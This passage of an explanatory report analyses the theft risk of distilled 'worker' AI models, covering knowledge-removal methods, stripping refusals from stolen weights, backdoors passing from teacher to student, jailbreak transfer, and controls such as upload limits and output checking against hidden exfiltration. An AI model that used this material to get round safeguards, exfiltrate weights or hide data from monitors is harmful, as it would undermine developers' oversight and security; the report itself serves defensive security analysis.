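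A thief might still use the worker to practice attacks on the developer's other models. Prompts that get around one model's safeguards sometimes work on another, and a student that imitates its teacher closely may share some of its weaknesses. The thief could search for such prompts on his own computers, where the developer can't monitor the attempts, and then try the best ones on the developer's products. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* also cites work in which backdoors, hidden triggers that change a model's behavior, passed from teacher to student, so a backdoor in the worker could be a clue to one in the teacher. To use these prompts or backdoors against the teacher itself, however, the thief would need a way to send it prompts, which a sealed site is meant to prevent.

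A weaker model can put a stronger one at risk without containing its weights. In August 2026, researchers found that a developer's weaker models could expose the hidden reasoning of its stronger ones. The developer has since fixed the flaw.

### Files and tools within reach

A deployed worker model can use far more information than its weights hold. It might search the codebase, read the results of last week's experiments and send difficult problems to the teacher. None of this information enters the weights unless the developer later trains on it. Someone who copies only the weights, perhaps from a backup, gets the model's research skills but not its access to company documents.

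An intruder who takes over the machine where the worker runs is in a much better position. He can read whatever documents the worker has open and use its passwords to fetch others. He may also be able to query the teacher, which outsiders normally can't do, and distil from its answers. This access could be a better source of algorithmic insights than the weights, because he could read the original training program, which a model may remember incompletely or incorrectly.

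A developer can therefore keep a secret out of the weights by leaving it in documents that the worker reads when needed. The developer can limit each worker to the documents for its current task and withdraw access after a break-in, which it can't do with knowledge inside a stolen model. This helps against someone who gets only the weights, but does little against an intruder on the research cluster unless the developer protects the documents better than it protects the worker that reads them.

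## Whether dangerous or secret knowledge can be kept out of a worker

A developer could reply that a worker doesn't need to know everything its teacher knows. If the worker never learns weapons-related biology or the company's training recipes, nobody can get that knowledge by stealing its weights. The developer could filter the worker's training data, make the teacher forget some subjects before distilling from it, or replace one general worker with several narrow specialists. In experiments on fairly small models, these methods removed factual knowledge quite well. But none of them can remove a skill that the worker needs for its job.

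### Filtering the training data

The simplest method is to delete text on a subject before training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this on biological weapons, using fairly harmless facts about viruses and bioterrorism as a stand-in for dangerous ones. A program first searched each training document for blocklisted terms such as "pathogen". More than 90 percent of the documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training set. A classifier (a small model that sorts texts) then processed the rest and discarded those it classified as being about the target subject. The filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and discarded every document with two or more of the terms.

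"Deep Ignorance" compares models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering of the training data. On questions about biological threats, the filtered models did no better than chance when they had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives. Their performance in unrelated subjects didn't noticeably fall.

The researchers then retrained the filtered models on scientific text about the missing subjects, as a thief would. The models substantially resisted relearning the subjects for 10,000 training steps, on about 300 million tokens. Safeguards that suppress knowledge after a model has learned it usually fail within a few hundred steps.

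This would only delay a thief. The attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, so anyone able to run a worker could continue it for much longer. O'Brien and colleagues think good training material may be harder to get than computing power. The collection of datasets and tests they used cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble. That could deter an amateur, but not a state-backed group with a budget of $10 million.

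Later work has made filters more precise. Deleting whole documents also removes useful text, since a news report may contain only two sentences about a disease. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) instead deleted individual tokens about medicine. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, then predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they deleted whole documents, the figure was about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two medical exams and slightly worse than normal in biology, but no worse in other subjects.

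Filters also miss some of the text they are meant to catch. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, note that O'Brien's classifier catches 98 percent of the target documents only when more than half of what it flags is harmless. Their method reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted subject and erases that part after training. Text that the filter missed still tends to change mainly the reserved part, so erasing that part removes much of what the model learned from that text. They removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. Relearning biology took 92 million tokens, about the same as after strict filtering and seven times as many as after a standard method of making a trained model forget.

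Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also used the deleted text to push the model away from the subject. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting deleted medical text. In simplified form, the two kinds of step are

ordinary step: new weights = old weights − η × (gradient of the loss on the remaining text)

suppression step: new weights = old weights + c × η × (gradient of the loss on the deleted text)

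The gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, η sets the size of an ordinary step, and c, which was 3 or 5 in the main experiments, makes the suppression step larger.

Glarou and Jaggi then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model needed before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. A model with about 1 billion parameters needed 100,000 tokens with filtering alone and 2.1 million with suppression added. Both figures are far below O'Brien's 300 million, but the tests differ. A model can probably get better at predicting medical papers by learning how they are written, well before it can answer questions about medicine.

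The trend with model size is more useful for judging a worker. As the models grew ninefold, the retraining needed to undo filtering alone fell from 130,000 tokens to 100,000. When suppression was combined with filtering, the retraining needed rose more than fivefold over the same range of sizes. So a developer that relies on filtering alone can't assume a larger worker will be harder to retrain.

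### Unlearning followed by distillation

A developer may not want to filter its strongest model's training data, because it might want to use that model for medical research. It could instead apply unlearning to a copy of that model and distil the worker from the copy. Unlearning usually means fine-tuning a model until its answers on the unwanted subject are useless. On its own, unlearning is shallow, and a little more training can reverse it.

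In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean text, and another of the same design on English only. They then trained two students to copy the English-only model's outputs, one starting from the bilingual model and the other from random weights. Both students ended up with nearly the same outputs as the English-only model, on Korean text as well as English. But when the researchers trained all three on Korean, the formerly bilingual student relearned it much faster than the other two models learned it, and those two were about equally slow.

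The bilingual model apparently kept much of its Korean in its weights even though its answers changed. A fresh student lacks that knowledge because it learns only from the teacher's outputs, which contain very little useful Korean.

To make a worker this way, the developer would fine-tune a copy of the teacher to suppress the subject, then train a new student from random weights to match that copy's outputs on ordinary text. The developer wouldn't have to delete the subject from this text, because the student would learn the copy's poor predictions about it. Lee and colleagues needed labels for only about 0.01 percent of the training data. But the student can only be as good as the suppression. When one unlearning method damaged a teacher's addition and subtraction while removing its multiplication and division, distillation from that teacher also worked less well.

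Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model's weights instead of starting from nothing:

starting weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

With α at 0 there is no damage, and with α and β both at 1 the student starts fresh. More damage made relearning slower but took more training to repair. At the strongest setting, the student resisted relearning as well as a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80 percent of the computing power that retraining took. That is a lot of computation for a model that already works, but a developer making workers has to distill them anyway, so the extra computation is mostly in the unlearning step.

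The method did less well on an existing model, Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters. Lee and colleagues used a milder version and tested the result with questions related to biological weapons and cyberattacks. Relearning slowed, but the model's score on a test of general knowledge fell 4.88 percent, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers blame the short distillation, which used only 0.015 percent as much data as Gemma's original training.

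The need for a fresh start is a bigger problem for a worker, because developers usually begin distillation with a student that has already had general training. In the mathematics experiments described earlier, students also learned best from teachers that shared their origin. The student is in the same position as the bilingual model if its general training included the unwanted biology. The developer would have to filter that earlier training data as well, or pay to train the student from random weights on the teacher's outputs.

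### Narrow specialists

The developer could also divide the work among specialist models. One might repair training code, another prepare data and a third analyse results. A thief who stole one of them would get only part of what a general worker can do.

Narrow training doesn't always produce a good specialist. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) trained small networks to tell whether the number of ones in 16 particular positions of a string of zeros and ones was odd or even. None of 40 networks learned this when trained on the full task alone, even after 2 billion examples, but 27 of 40 did when also trained on four easier versions, each covering four of those positions. Michaud and colleagues call the task contrived, and point out that self-driving cars don't need to be trained on internet text. Still, debugging a training program draws on so many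 simpler skills that a specialist in it would probably need broad training too.

The developer could instead start with a general model and prune away whatever the specialist doesn't need. Michaud and colleagues tentatively found that pruning produced better small specialists than distillation did. But skills often share parts of a network. When they pruned a network as far as they could while keeping one skill, a little more training could often bring back some of another skill they had meant to remove. An extra stage of training that pushed unneeded weights towards zero made the removal cleaner.

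Specialists are also expensive, because a developer that filters the data separately for each one needs a full training run for each. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) added small removable modules to one model and trained each module on a single subject (virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics or the programming language Lisp). Deleting a module removed its subject about as well as filtering did, and one training run replaced five. The removal was only partial, though. In a harder test, where half of the training data had no labels, the model was as good at the deleted subjects as an ordinary model 60 percent of the way through training. A model trained on filtered data was as good as an ordinary model 85 percent of the way through.

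A developer using this design would have to delete the unneeded modules from every copy it sent to the research clusters. If it only switched them off, a thief could switch them on again.

Cheaper training wouldn't make the specialists easier to run. Demand for each kind of work changes from hour to hour, and a chip loaded with one specialist can't do another's job until it loads different weights. If each specialist had work only 60 percent of the time, the developer would need about two-thirds more chips for the same output, though smaller specialists would offset some of that increase. A single experiment may also involve writing code, noticing faulty data and interpreting a strange result, and each handover between specialists takes time and loses information. If all the specialists ran on the same cluster, an intruder might be able to copy them all.

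### The sizes tested

All of these experiments used models much smaller than a research worker is likely to be.

| Study | Parameters | What the researchers tried to remove |
|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Facts related to biological threats |
| Roland and colleagues | 50 million to 5 billion | Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, Lisp |
| Lee and colleagues | 100 million and 2 billion | Korean, some arithmetic, facts related to biological and cyber threats |
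| Rathi and Radford | 61 million to 1.8 billion | Medicine |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 113 million to 1 billion | Medicine |
| Shilov and colleagues | 8 million to 254 million | Spanish, biology |

Filtering may work on larger models. Two studies, one by Rathi and Radford and one by Roland and colleagues, found that the performance gap between filtered and unfiltered models on the removed subject widened with size. But larger models learn more from each example, so the few documents that a filter misses may do more harm. A capable worker might also work out some missing facts from general chemistry and biology, which models of the size tested could hardly do.

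### What a research worker could do without

Biology is the easiest subject to leave out. A worker that repairs training code has little use for virology, and the strongest model could handle the occasional biological question at the sealed site. Biological models have much more use for virology data, yet some of their developers already leave part of it out. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that the makers of Evo 2 excluded the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms.

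Roland and colleagues used Lisp as a stand-in for a company's private code, and removing it worked about as well as removing virology, so a developer could probably keep most of its code out of a worker's weights in the same way. But the developer's own secrets are harder to leave out than virology, because the teacher's solutions to the company's real problems are full of private code and are also the best training examples for the worker. The developer could have the teacher solve problems in public code instead, and accept a worker that knows less about the company's tools.

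A worker that lacked such knowledge could still look it up. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models 1,000 biology questions, each with a research-paper summary that contained the answer, and the models did well. A worker could likewise read a page about a secret training technique and apply it. Working in a large private codebase would be harder, because the worker would first have to find the right pages and then reread them for each new task.

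Skill at cyberattacks is much harder to separate from the job. Finding out why a large program crashes takes many of the same steps whether you want to repair it or break into it. OpenAI seems to accept this connection, because it drew conclusions about the spread of attack skills from students trained on programming and defensive security work. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of the training documents. The ability to understand code doesn't fit that description.

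Neither cybersecurity study tested how well a strong programming model could still program after losing its ability to attack software. Roland and colleagues removed what a model had learned from research papers on cybersecurity, and Lee and colleagues tested a model's answers to questions. Roland and colleagues concede that when a dangerous skill overlaps heavily with a useful one, no method may be able to separate them. A developer could still delete descriptions of known attacks, which might make a worker less able to attack the hardest targets, such as web browsers.

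Skill at AI research can't be removed from a worker, because the worker is there to do that research. A specialist has less of this skill than a general worker, but only because it can do less of the research.

### What a thief would still get

A thief can supply missing facts as the developer does, by giving the worker documents to read. Some safeguards made O'Brien's models worse at using dangerous facts from a document, but none worked once the researchers had also retrained the model. However, the researchers made the task easier by supplying the right paper with each question, and a thief without training in biology might not know which papers to look for.

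A thief could also give the same papers to an open-weight model, whose developer may never have filtered its data. Filtering therefore removes most of a worker's special value to someone who wants a biological weapon, but not its lead in general ability. That lead could still matter, because a more able model can make better use of the facts a thief adds, as the fictional Agent-3-mini did in *AI 2027*.

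Secrets are different because a thief can't supply a document he doesn't have. Keeping secrets out of the weights is probably the most valuable use of these methods for a developer, as long as the developer protects the documents separately.

A worker would keep most of its cyber skill even if dangerous knowledge were kept out of it. It would already understand the code, and a thief could fill gaps with public descriptions of attacks. A rival laboratory or a state that wanted the worker for AI research would lose even less. It would not get the developer's private techniques, but it would still get a capable research assistant, and its staff could teach it how their laboratory works.

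## What a thief could do with a stolen worker

Most thieves would first remove a stolen worker's refusals so that it would help with attacks. They could then run as many copies as their chips allow, train the worker further, or use it to build better models.

### Removing the safeguards

A thief who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters and monitoring. The copied model will still refuse some requests, but it learned to refuse in training, so more training can change that. The thief can give it dangerous requests and reward answers that comply until it stops refusing. RAND warns that stolen weights give an attacker "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them".

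A stolen worker might have few refusals for a thief to remove. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's safety team puts less effort into preventing misuse of Agent-3 because the company plans to keep the model in-house. A real developer could easily reason the same way about its workers.

OpenAI measured what such retraining achieves before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker who had skilled staff and a computing budget of at least a million dollars but couldn't have trained such a model from scratch. Someone who steals a worker could well be in that position. The researchers rewarded the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusals fell to nearly 0 percent, and it kept its general ability.

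They then tried to make the model more dangerous. For biology, they used reinforcement learning to train it to answer questions using a web browser. Some of the questions were about laboratory instructions into which OpenAI's o3 had inserted mistakes. On a test about creating biological threats, the released model refused to answer and scored zero, while the retrained model did better than human experts. The retrained model still did worse than experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures. It also scored below o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, and o3 was below OpenAI's High threshold.

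Training on 264 hacking challenges achieved less. The model's score on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error, and neither it nor o3 completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals did not help. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as misjudging time limits and giving up on promising approaches too soon, and OpenAI had already trained it extensively in general skills of that kind. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers judged the retrained model below the High threshold in both fields.

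OpenAI wanted to release the model, so it had an interest in this result. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that more training data and better tools might have achieved more. But their explanation is plausible. Most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and adding a browser, which let the model use abilities it mostly already had.

If that holds for other models, the danger of a stolen worker depends mainly on the skills it already has when stolen. This is reassuring about gpt-oss but not about a worker as capable as GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI rates that model Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology before any retraining, so a thief would need only the first and easiest step.

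### Running many copies

If a worker costs a fifth as much to run as its teacher, a thief with enough chips to run 1,000 copies of the teacher could run 5,000 copies of the worker. The true cost ratio may differ from the ratio of developers' prices. The thief would also probably get fewer copies per chip without the developer's own software.

A thief is unlikely to make money by selling public access to these copies. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a large developer has more chips and lower costs, and could respond by releasing its own best model. The developer could also train a secret phrase into its models and use it to recognize stolen copies behind another company's service. Some thieves might release a copy anyway. In the fictional scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a Chinese company fine-tunes a stolen American model for release as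 Deep-1. But most thieves would find the copies more useful in private, where several can attempt the same task.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose the teacher solves a task half the time and the worker solves it one time in five. For the cost of one attempt by the teacher, the thief gets five by the worker. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds and k is the number of attempts. With p at 0.2 and k at 5, this is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent. The worker therefore does better than the teacher for the same money. It would match the teacher even if each attempt succeeded only 13 percent of the time.

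The calculation assumes that the worker has the same chance of solving every task. A worker that solves 20 percent of tasks on average might solve some reliably and others never. The table shows how much this matters. For comparison, the teacher solves 50 percent of the tasks with one attempt each.

| The worker's chance of success per attempt | Tasks it solves in five attempts |
|---|---|
| 20% on every task | 67% |
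| 40% on half the tasks, zero on the rest | 46% |
| 100% on a fifth of the tasks, zero on the rest | 20% |

Real models have tasks that they almost never solve. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, on the 500 software faults in SWE-bench Verified. It fixed 67.0 percent of them in one attempt. At least one attempt was right for 79.0 percent of the faults when it had eight attempts at each, and for 79.2 percent when it had 16. If its chance had been 67 percent on each fault, eight attempts would have fixed nearly all of them.

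On some tasks, a thief can solve more problems by making far more attempts. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reported that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters found the right answer to 82.9 percent of a set of mathematics problems within 100 attempts, and to 98.4 percent within 10,000. But making a hundred times as many attempts would cost far more than any amount saved by using a smaller model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests that extra computing helps most when a model is moderately good at a task, because a very weak model mostly repeats its failures and a very strong one has little room to improve.

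Wallace and colleagues used a version of the formula that allows for attempts failing together:

1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

If α is 1, the attempts are independent. If it is 0.5, 100 attempts count as only 10 independent ones, and the five worker attempts in the example succeed 39 percent of the time instead of 67 percent. They estimated from gpt-oss's results that the model would need 367 attempts per task to solve 75 percent of the professional hacking challenges. They think a well-funded attacker might be able to make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but hundreds of attempts on a live system would probably expose the attacker.

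### Answers that nobody can check

A correct answer among many wrong ones is useful only if the thief can find it. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) describes a test in which doubling the attempts from 8 to 16 raised the share of hard problems with at least one right answer from 60.3 to 68.9 percent. The selection method still chose a right answer for about 38 percent of the hard problems. Wallace and colleagues similarly found that taking gpt-oss's most common answer over many attempts didn't improve its biology scores.

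Selection can work much better for software. Sunkaraneni and colleagues had a model reject bad repairs and compare the rest in pairs, without seeing the tests that decided the final score. With eight attempts per task, this system solved 76.4 percent of the tasks, close to the 79.0 percent a perfect judge would have reached. The judge did better when it could see the surrounding code. On repairs written by another model, Qwen3.6-27B, it recovered 40 percent of the possible gain with that code and 24 percent without it.

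Automatic tests help less if they let wrong answers through. Suppose 20 percent of a worker's programs are right and another 20 percent are wrong but pass the thief's tests. However many times the thief tries, the first program to pass is right only half the time, which is no better than a single attempt by the teacher. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that weaker models wrote such programs more often than stronger ones. When they counted the harm from faulty programs as well as the benefit from good ones, the best number of attempts was often below 10, even if computing was free. The models they tested are now old, but the argument applies to any model and any imperfect test.

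Repeated attempts therefore help some thieves much more than others. An attacker can test a browser attack on his own computer and see immediately whether it works, but a biological experiment can take weeks, and if it fails, an amateur may not understand why. AI research has tasks of both kinds. Measuring whether a program runs faster takes minutes, while finding out whether a new technique improves a large model may require an expensive training run.

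### How far extra computing can make up for a weaker model

Sunkaraneni and colleagues found that extra attempts could cancel out the savings from using a small model. With a cheaper version of the selection method, GPT-5.4 nano solved 76.2 percent of the tasks at $1.10 each. Anthropic's much stronger Claude Opus 4.5 had a reported score of 76.4 percent at $1.05. The test conditions differed, so the figures show only that the costs were similar.

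*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that copies of a small model achieved more when they cooperated. Copies of Qwen3.8-27B, which has 27 billion parameters, spent 12 hours on each of 12 automatically scored tasks, such as speeding up the code that runs AI models, attacking a browser and writing out a difficult proof in a form a computer can check. Adding more independent copies soon stopped helping much, and 50 of them achieved 81 to 100 percent of the improvement that 100 achieved.

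Teams of ten copies that shared notes on a forum did better than copies working separately. With 100 copies in total, the best of ten teams scored an average of 27 percent higher than the best of 100 separate copies. On the proof, the best separate copy scored 19.0 points out of 100 and the best team scored 54.8. But a single team of 100 did worse than ten teams of ten on all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried it.

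Wang and colleagues also compared these teams with five copies of GPT-5.6 Sol at the same total cost. The small model's teams won on four of the eight tasks compared. The comparison probably favors the small model, because they counted only chip costs for Qwen but used OpenAI's selling price for Sol, which presumably includes a profit. A thief would pay only for chips, whether they stole the worker or the teacher. Even so, the result suggests that many cheap copies can make up for a large difference in ability when a computer can score the work.

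### Training the worker further

A thief can improve a stolen worker by training it on its own successful attempts. He runs the worker many times on tasks with checkable answers, keeps the attempts that succeed, and trains the worker to produce them on the first try. He then repeats the process with the improved worker on harder tasks. *AI 2027* describes a similar cycle and compares it to the training of AlphaGo, whose developers used search to find better Go moves than its network would have chosen alone, then trained the network to choose them.

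Stroebl and colleagues point out that with this method, if the tests are imperfect, some of the attempts the thief keeps are wrong, and the worker learns from those too. The gpt-oss study suggests that further training adds little to skills the developer has already trained hard. The thief would probably gain more by training the worker for something the developer had no reason to teach it, such as using a rival laboratory's tools or attacking a particular country's equipment.

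The thief could also use the worker as a teacher for his own model. This might suit a laboratory that has designed a model to run well on its own chips, although a teacher may be less effective if it is unrelated to the model it trains. A thief with no such model would do better to keep training the worker.

In both cases, the thief benefits from training data he never paid for. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain spends billions of dollars paying people to record themselves solving long tasks. A worker distilled from a model trained on those recordings would have some of the same skills, even if the recordings stayed secret.

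### Whether it would speed up a rival's research

Banerjee thinks research is a good reason to steal an unreleased model. He argues that if the model makes its developer's research five times faster, it could do the same for the thief and help a lagging country overtake the leader.

*AI 2027* describes a fictional theft of this kind in detail. In early 2026, Agent-1 makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50 percent faster, so one week of research with the model achieves as much as a week and a half without it. *AI 2027* estimates that China could speed up its research by nearly 50 percent by stealing Agent-1, but China waits for a better model and steals Agent-2 in February 2027.

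In Dean's account, China is about six months behind before the theft. By August, its leading company, DeepCent, has trained the stolen model further and is two months behind. DeepCent also has spies inside OpenBrain and control of almost all of China's AI computing power, so the theft may account for only part of the improvement. OpenBrain then begins to pull away again. Its newer models speed up its research by a factor of 25, compared with 10 for DeepCent's, and it has 20 percent of the world's AI computing power to DeepCent's 10.

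These numbers are forecasters' guesses, and the stolen model in the story is OpenBrain's strongest rather than a worker. In their estimate for Agent-1, the forecasters also seem to assume that China has almost no useful AI assistants of its own. A real rival would already be using its own models or open-weight ones, so it would gain only the stolen model's advantage over those.

There is much less evidence about real research. The fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic reported from Mythos Preview applies to the work of its staff, not the speed of its research as a whole. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, of which staff spend five working and five waiting for experiments. If they work four times faster, the project takes 6.25 weeks, so it is only 1.6 times faster.

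GPT-6.2 Sol did not reach the High threshold for AI self-improvement, which OpenAI defined in 2025 as equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. A model can fall short of that demanding threshold and still help with engineering. Three of Wang and colleagues' tasks were to speed up code that runs on AI chips. On one of them, a team of ten copies of a small model wrote code that was on average 80 percent faster than a single copy's.

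The value of a stolen worker could rise sharply as models get better at research, even if the worker lag and the open-weight lag stayed the same. Suppose that, compared with working without AI, a rival's own models make its research 1.5 times as fast and a stolen worker would make it twice as fast. If the worker stays ahead of the rival's alternatives for two months, the rival does four months' worth of unaided research in that time instead of three. With its own models, it would have needed about three more weeks to do the same work. If the worker instead made research five times as fast, the theft would save nearly five months.

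### A thief with few chips

A thief who is short of chips may get more from a worker than from its teacher, partly because a smaller model is easier to fit into memory. *AI 2027* puts the weights of Agent-2 at about 3 terabytes, while a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has about 1.1 terabytes of memory. The thief would have to link three such servers to run Agent-2. A worker a fifth of the size would fit on one, with memory left over for the task.

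Research assistants also use chips that could otherwise run experiments. Suppose a rival wants 250 assistants, and each copy of the teacher needs eight chips while a worker needs a fifth as many. The teachers would take 2,000 chips and the workers 400. If the rival had 10,000 chips, it would have 8,000 left for experiments with the teacher and 9,600 with the worker, or 20 percent more. If it had only 2,500 chips, it would have 500 left with the teacher and 2,100 with the worker, more than four times as many.

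But the teacher might choose better experiments. If its experiments were useful twice as often as the worker's, the rival with 10,000 chips would do better with the teacher, but the rival with 2,500 would still do better with the worker. Export controls that keep chips scarce would therefore reduce what a thief could do with either model, but would make the worker more attractive than the teacher.

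A thief would need more than chips to use a stolen worker. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's research would slow by half without its human researchers, even with hundreds of thousands of AI copies doing most of the work. Russia steals OpenBrain's techniques in the story but can do little with them because it has no major AI project of its own. A stolen worker could write much of the code for such a project, but someone would still have to supply the training data and decide which of the worker's ideas deserved a large training run.

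## How size and number of copies affect the chance of theft

A worker is probably easier to steal than its teacher. Its smaller weights file takes less time to copy, and the developer keeps copies in more places, where more people work. The months-of-lead rule roughly estimates what a thief would gain, but a developer deciding how to protect a worker also needs to know how likely theft is.

### The network in the SL5 draft

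The SL5 draft standard describes the strictest version of a sealed site. The site's isolated network can span several buildings, including offices in other cities, but every room with access to it must meet the same physical requirements. These include a ban on wireless devices and shielding that stops electronic equipment from emitting readable signals. Traffic between buildings passes through two encryption devices in a row, made by different suppliers, so a flaw in one supplier's device doesn't expose the traffic.

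Each weight enclave holding the covered models stays within one facility, and no network link directly connects two enclaves. All work that needs the weights happens inside, including training, answering prompts and studying the model's internals. Only code that the developer has tested and signed can run there, so nobody can write and run new code on the spot.

Automated research would be very slow under those rules because it involves constantly writing and running new programs. Thiergart and colleagues therefore put the experiments on the wider network, where code written by a covered model runs in a confined environment with few privileges. They also suggest that a covered model could send out only high-level plans, which "less capable models" would carry out as workers.

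A worker model on that wider network would still be much safer than one on an ordinary research cluster, because a thief would first have to get into an isolated network in a shielded building. Under the draft, workers would therefore get a middle level of protection, but only if the developer has built the whole network.

### A limit on outgoing data

Hardware at the enclave's boundary also limits how fast data can leave, so the limit should hold even if an undetected thief controls the computers inside. Greenblatt (2024), in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, points out that this protects weights better than smaller secrets such as emails or source code. RAND put the weights of frontier models in the terabytes as early as 2024.

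The shortest time a thief needs is

days to copy = size of the weights / daily limit

Thiergart and colleagues don't propose a figure for the limit, so the numbers here are only illustrative. With a limit of 10 gigabytes (GB) a day, a teacher with 5,000 GB of weights would take 500 days to copy, and a worker a tenth of the size would take 50. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) warns that compressing the weights could cut a transfer from months to days, so both could be much quicker to copy in practice. Copying could also take longer, because these figures assume that the thief uses the whole daily limit, leaving nothing for the model's real work.

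The longer the copying takes, the more chances the developer has to catch the thief. If the developer had a 1 percent chance of noticing on any given day, a thief would finish a 50-day copy unnoticed 61 percent of the time and a 500-day copy less than 1 percent of the time.

The model also gets older while the thief is copying it. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) notes that if a leak takes months or years, the model may no longer be valuable by the time the thief has it. If open-weight models trail the teacher by six months, they will overtake the stolen version long before the 500 days needed to copy it are up. A worker two months behind the teacher has a four-month lead over open models, and about 2.4 months of that would remain after a 50-day copy. The thief's total advantage until open models catch up grows with the square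 of the lead, so the thief would get about a third of what an instant copy would have given.

A developer could use this to choose a limit. The copy has to take longer than the lead lasts:

daily limit < size of the weights / days of lead

For the teacher in this example, with a lead of six months, any limit below about 27 GB a day would be enough, while the worker would need a limit below about 4 GB a day. Compression would lower both figures.

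Workers need a looser limit on outgoing data than their teacher because they write so much more. Greenblatt guessed that a developer's best model would generate roughly as many tokens as it has parameters, since a developer that needed far more output would do better to spend the money on training a better model. Developers build cheaper models to run heavily, so those models generate far more tokens for their size. Even for the best model, Greenblatt gave only about a 25 percent chance that a limit could cheaply rule out theft over the network.

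If 250,000 workers each write a million tokens a day, they produce about 1,000 GB of text daily, at about four bytes per token. A limit on outgoing data high enough to let all of it out would also let a thief copy the worker's weights in half a day. Much of this text could stay on the cluster where the workers run, but the developer would then have to treat the whole cluster as an enclave. Thiergart and colleagues accept that the limit only works if the weights are much larger than the outputs, and call for other controls when they aren't.

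Checking the outputs is one such control. Rinberg and colleagues developed a method in which a separate trusted computer reruns the model and checks whether it would have written the outgoing text. With a Qwen model of 30 billion parameters, an intruder could use less than 0.5 percent of the traffic to hide stolen data. At that rate, the workers' 1,000 GB a day would hide at most 5 GB, and copying the worker would take at least 100 days. But the method covers only text that the model writes. A research cluster also sends and receives datasets and experiment results, which a developer would have to check in some other way.

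### What workers do for the teacher's security

Running the workers outside the enclave makes a tight limit on the teacher's output much more practical. A plan of 2,000 words is about 2,700 tokens, or 11 kilobytes, so 10,000 plans a day come to about 0.1 GB. If the developer limited output to that amount, copying the teacher's 5,000 GB would take about 137 years.

The teacher could send out even less than that. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's small Claude Haiku model ask the much stronger Claude Opus ten yes-or-no questions about each problem and then revise its answer. Only the ten answers had to pass between the models. Haiku then solved 7 to 72 percent of the problems that it had first got wrong and Opus had got right, depending on the benchmark.

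Most of that improvement seems to have come from Haiku thinking again, since it did nearly as well on most of the benchmarks when it answered its own questions. On one set of programming problems, for example, it recovered 36.4 percent with its own answers and 37.9 percent with Opus's. Yes-or-no answers probably wouldn't help a worker enough on a research problem. A plan of several pages should be more useful, and ten thousand such plans would still fit under a very low limit.

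### Getting the worker out of the enclave

Making a worker takes much more data than directing one. If the developer distilled the worker from 100 billion tokens of the teacher's text, that text would be about 400 GB and take 40 days to transfer out at 10 GB a day. A total of 100 billion tokens is plausible, and somewhat less than the three Chinese companies are thought to have collected from Claude.

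Compression would also shorten the transfer. According to the Haiku study by Rinberg and colleagues, common compression software shrinks most text to about a third of its size, and methods that use a language model to predict the text can shrink it to about a tenth. The transfer would then take 13 days with common software or 4 days with a language model.

The teacher's full probabilities would be much harder to move out. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and two bytes per probability, each position takes up 200 kilobytes, so 100 billion positions would take up 20 million GB, which could never leave under such a limit. On-policy distillation can work with one score for each token the student writes, or about 200 GB in all, but the developer would have to keep sending the student's attempts in and the scores out.

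Training the worker inside the enclave and releasing the finished weights would be simpler. Sending the weights out over the network would take 50 days, so the developer would probably carry them out on an encrypted drive, as the draft standard requires for any transfer too large for the limit. A developer that made a new worker every two months would carry out a drive six times a year.

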